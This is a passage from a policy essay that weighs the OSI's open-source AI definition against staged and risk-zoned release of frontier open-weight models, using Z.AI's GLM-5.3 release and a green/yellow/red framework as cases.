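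| Subscription or programming interface | Paying customers | No; users cannot study, change or share the weights |
| Public weights under Z.AI's licence | Anyone, but the largest hosting companies need a review | No; the review is a form of permission, and data information is missing |
| The same weights under the MIT licence | Anyone | No; data information and some of the code would still be missing |
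| MIT licence, complete code and full data information | Anyone | Yes |

Some of the training code is public because Z.AI built its training system on two open-source tools. But the OSAID requires all of the training code, including the code that prepared the data. Z.AI has not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3.

In the last row, the release would qualify despite the two-week delay. The OSAID applies to what a developer has published, regardless of how long it waited or whom it consulted first. A developer whose staged release ends with publication therefore has to wait only a few weeks to call the model open source. The definition conflicts with staged release only when the developer stops at a vetted stage because it has found the model too dangerous to publish.

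This makes the complaint about a pass-or-fail label less serious. The OSI gives no credit for intermediate stages, but Z.AI used them anyway and got credit elsewhere, including from Wagner in the international press.

### Did the stages make GLM-5.3 safer?

Once the weights were public, any safeguards that Z.AI strengthened in August would mostly stop casual misuse, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could no longer control how people modified or used the model. Repairs to vulnerable software last longer than those safeguards. The company published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects on launch day, so its models had found them before the delay began. The number therefore does not measure what the extra two weeks achieved.

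People disagreed about how dangerous GLM-5.3 was. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing closed models, though it also publishes open-weight ones. Earlier tests of a different model, Kimi K3, were more reassuring. In July, the US and UK governments' AI institutes tested it on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and it never managed the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code they like. The best closed models, without their safeguards, managed it on 20 tasks on average. However, Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.AI's own comparison, well below GLM-5.3, so the institutes' result may not apply to GLM-5.3.

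Z.AI would have to remove the security review from its licence to satisfy the OSAID, but this would probably not add much risk. The clause is unlikely to affect a criminal who runs the weights on their own hardware, and it doesn't apply to small hosting companies, which may have weaker controls than the large ones it covers. The review could still be useful if Z.AI used it to make large hosts watch for misuse, since hosting lets people without expensive hardware use the model. But Brand and Lambert discuss the clause, along with the Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 licences, as part of a trend towards more restrictive terms among leading Chinese developers. They point out that the English text does not define "affiliates", so some companies won't know whether they need a review.

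### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework for open-weight models at or near the frontier. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people will run the model
- the threat source, meaning who could misuse it or what else could go wrong
- the enabling capability, meaning what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning
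- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand and recover from the harm

A model crosses a risk threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The framework has no formula for this, so the developer must make an overall judgement. A model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable later, once defenders have caught up. The thresholds are also lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot monitor or block the people who download the weights.

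The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Release option | Could it qualify under the OSAID? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects | Yes, if the developer also meets the other requirements |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Staged release, vetted access for researchers and auditors, access for particular uses, or hosting while the developer considers publishing | No, while access remains restricted |
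| Red | Unacceptable, for example because the model crosses a limit for biological or cyber threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again | No, because there is no release |

The framework and the OSAID conflict mainly in the yellow zone. In the green zone a developer can follow both, and in the red zone no developer is seeking a label from the OSI.

The yellow zone also covers both restricting access to vetted researchers indefinitely and staged release, which usually ends with public weights. Once the weights are public, the developer loses most of the controls that made the risk tolerable, so publishing them makes sense only if something has changed since the first stage. For example, tests may have shown that the model is less dangerous than the developer feared, or defenders may have had time to prepare.

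Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 to illustrate a staged release, but do not say which zone it was in or what had changed by the end of August. They write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.AI's launch statement of 14 August, which announced this plan too early to show whether the company followed it. The model card lists benchmark scores but not the results of the safety evaluation. Since Z.AI employees helped write the framework, outsiders need those results to judge whether the company applied its own rules well.

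GLM-5.3 does support one of the framework's recommendations, which is to retest a model after any important change, including one made in post-training. A developer that relied on its tests of GLM-5.2 because the base model was the same would have missed the large improvement in hacking ability.

### Other ways to tie openness to risk

Özcan and colleagues would also make openness depend on demonstrated safety, but they want AI safety institutes and other outside experts to help set the standards. This would address a weakness in voluntary schemes, where one company may withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. They accept that some future models may be too capable for any form of openness to be safe, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

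Another approach is to regulate all capable models the same way. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, summarises a July 2026 statement in which Anthropic opposed a ban on open weights but called for compulsory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model is released. This rule would need a measure of capability but no definition of open source.

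Anthropic had declined to sign the industry letter on open weights that came out a few days earlier. The signatories, who included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, conceded that publishing weights carries "real and distinct risks", according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argued in the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, that open weights lower prices through competition and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. These reasons for publishing weights apply whether or not the OSI would call the model open source.

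The OSI joined a similar call on 15 September, when Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorsed a statement by the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University in which the OSI leads on policy. The forum wants more investment and collaboration to develop open models faster in the United States, and the OSI cites competition, local control and lower costs as the reasons. The statement covers the benefits of open-weight models as well as open-source AI, so the OSI is also promoting releases that would not meet its own definition. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) called in August for "truly open source" models for science and society.

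Unlike the risk-based proposals, the OSI's announcement does not mention a capability level above which a developer should run extra tests or withhold the weights. This omission matters because the announcement's title is about the frontier, where publishing weights is most likely to be dangerous. If the government or a charity funded a frontier model on condition that its developer publish the weights, the call could lead to a more hazardous release more directly than any clause of the OSAID. But an American model would add less risk if people would otherwise download an equally capable Chinese one. The call is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell which will happen.

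### Do developers publish weights to earn the name?

A hosted model can never be open source under the OSAID, however carefully outsiders audit it. If the "open source" label were valuable enough, some developers might therefore publish weights they would otherwise have kept private. Özcan and colleagues describe other motives for publishing weights. A company may want to make a kind of AI cheap so that more people buy its other products, or to encourage others to build on its model. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal tests miss. A company can achieve all of these aims with a model it calls "open weight".

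Z.AI's behaviour also suggests that the open-source label mattered less to it than its other aims. It gave up an approved licence for its most capable model, but kept the MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that people had downloaded nearly five times as often by 2 September. Even so, IT之家 wrote in its headline that Z.AI "open-sourced" the larger model's weights. When journalists use the term this way, a developer can get the prestige of open source just by publishing weights. That prestige may then encourage hazardous releases, but this would result from people ignoring the OSAID rather than following it.

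The simplest explanation for most of this is that leading developers ignore the definitions. If they do, their releases should look much the same as they would without the OSAID. Mozilla's survey of open releases fits this explanation, as do the new Chinese licences, which depart from the OSI's rules where the developers' interests require it. Tse and colleagues cite the OSAID as treating openness as a spectrum, although the OSI insists on a threshold. Z.AI's employees helped write that passage, so the company does not seem to have been trying hard to meet the threshold. It would be good evidence against this explanation if a leading developer had published its training code, or abandoned a plan to vet users, because it wanted to call its model open source. None of the releases discussed here is such a case.

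The explanation is less convincing for the older software definition. The OSI helped make Apache 2.0 a standard choice, which may be part of why developers, including Google and Meta, dropped bans on harmful uses from some popular models. This is the best-supported case of a definition influencing a release. But the added risk is probably small, because such bans were hard to enforce.

The definitions may also have a broader influence. Smith and colleagues argue that whoever defines openness gains power to set the agenda, and cite research that treats such definitions as tools for shaping regulation, liability and incentives. Decades of campaigning by the OSI and the Free Software Foundation may plausibly have made publishing seem admirable in itself, even to developers who have never read the OSAID. Altman's remark about the wrong side of history sounds like a response to such a norm, but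 it came so soon after DeepSeek's R1 that competition could explain it equally well.

### Could the definitions make releases safer?

The OSAID may also have too little influence on developers to deliver its possible benefits. Its requirements to share code and information about training data would help auditors, but leading developers do not meet them. Even if the OSI has persuaded some companies to call their models "open weight" instead of "open source", the weights are just as dangerous under either name.

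The OSAID also allows developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, but gives them no reason to do so. The definition could help indirectly by making the code for a good filter available to other developers. This benefit currently depends on smaller projects such as Olmo, whose own models are less likely to be dangerous.

If the OSAID did become influential, its effect would depend on what a developer would otherwise have done. Let $W$ be the weights and $I$ the code and data information. For a developer that was going to publish its weights anyway, the definition changes the risk by

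$$R(W + I) - R(W),$$

which may well be negative, because most of the additional material is more useful to auditors than to attackers. For a developer that would otherwise have offered only a hosted service, $H$, the change is

$$R(W + I) - R(H).$$

A release is more likely to add danger if the model is capable, because the developer also gives up control of the weights. Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing weights, data and code together gives attackers more to work with. The evidence for this is much stronger for weights than for data or code, so most of the added danger would arise if a definition led a closed developer to publish its weights.

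### The case for leaving safety to the law

The OSI responds that a definition should settle what freedoms people have, and that the responsible development and use of AI is a separate discussion, which includes government regulation. It refers readers to the principles for trustworthy AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

There are good practical reasons for this division. The OSI reviews legal documents, not AI systems, so it could not tell whether a model can break into a company's network. A safety test would also make the name unstable, because a model might be too dangerous to publish when it is new but ordinary two years later, and its status would have to change even though its files had not. Above all, a law can bind developers who disregard the OSI. If the leading developers ignore the OSAID, a safety clause would mostly burden the few small projects that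 follow it.

A developer that vets its users or bans harmful uses cannot call its model open source under the OSI's definition, so the OSI overstates its case when it says the definition creates no barriers to responsible practice. Losing the name matters little as long as nothing important depends on it, but it matters more when a government gives open-source developers a legal benefit. Legislators then need to set their own conditions, as the EU recognised when it excluded models with systemic risk from its open-source exemption.

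The OSI's division of labour also depends on laws that are still new. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should publish an advanced model's weights. The EU's safety duties for the most advanced open models came later, and the Commission has been able to enforce them for only a few months.

The OSI's support for open frontier models is harder to defend on these grounds, because here the OSI is recommending releases, not just defining a term. It could keep its definition and still advise developers to restrict access to models that are too dangerous to publish, even though those models would not be open source.
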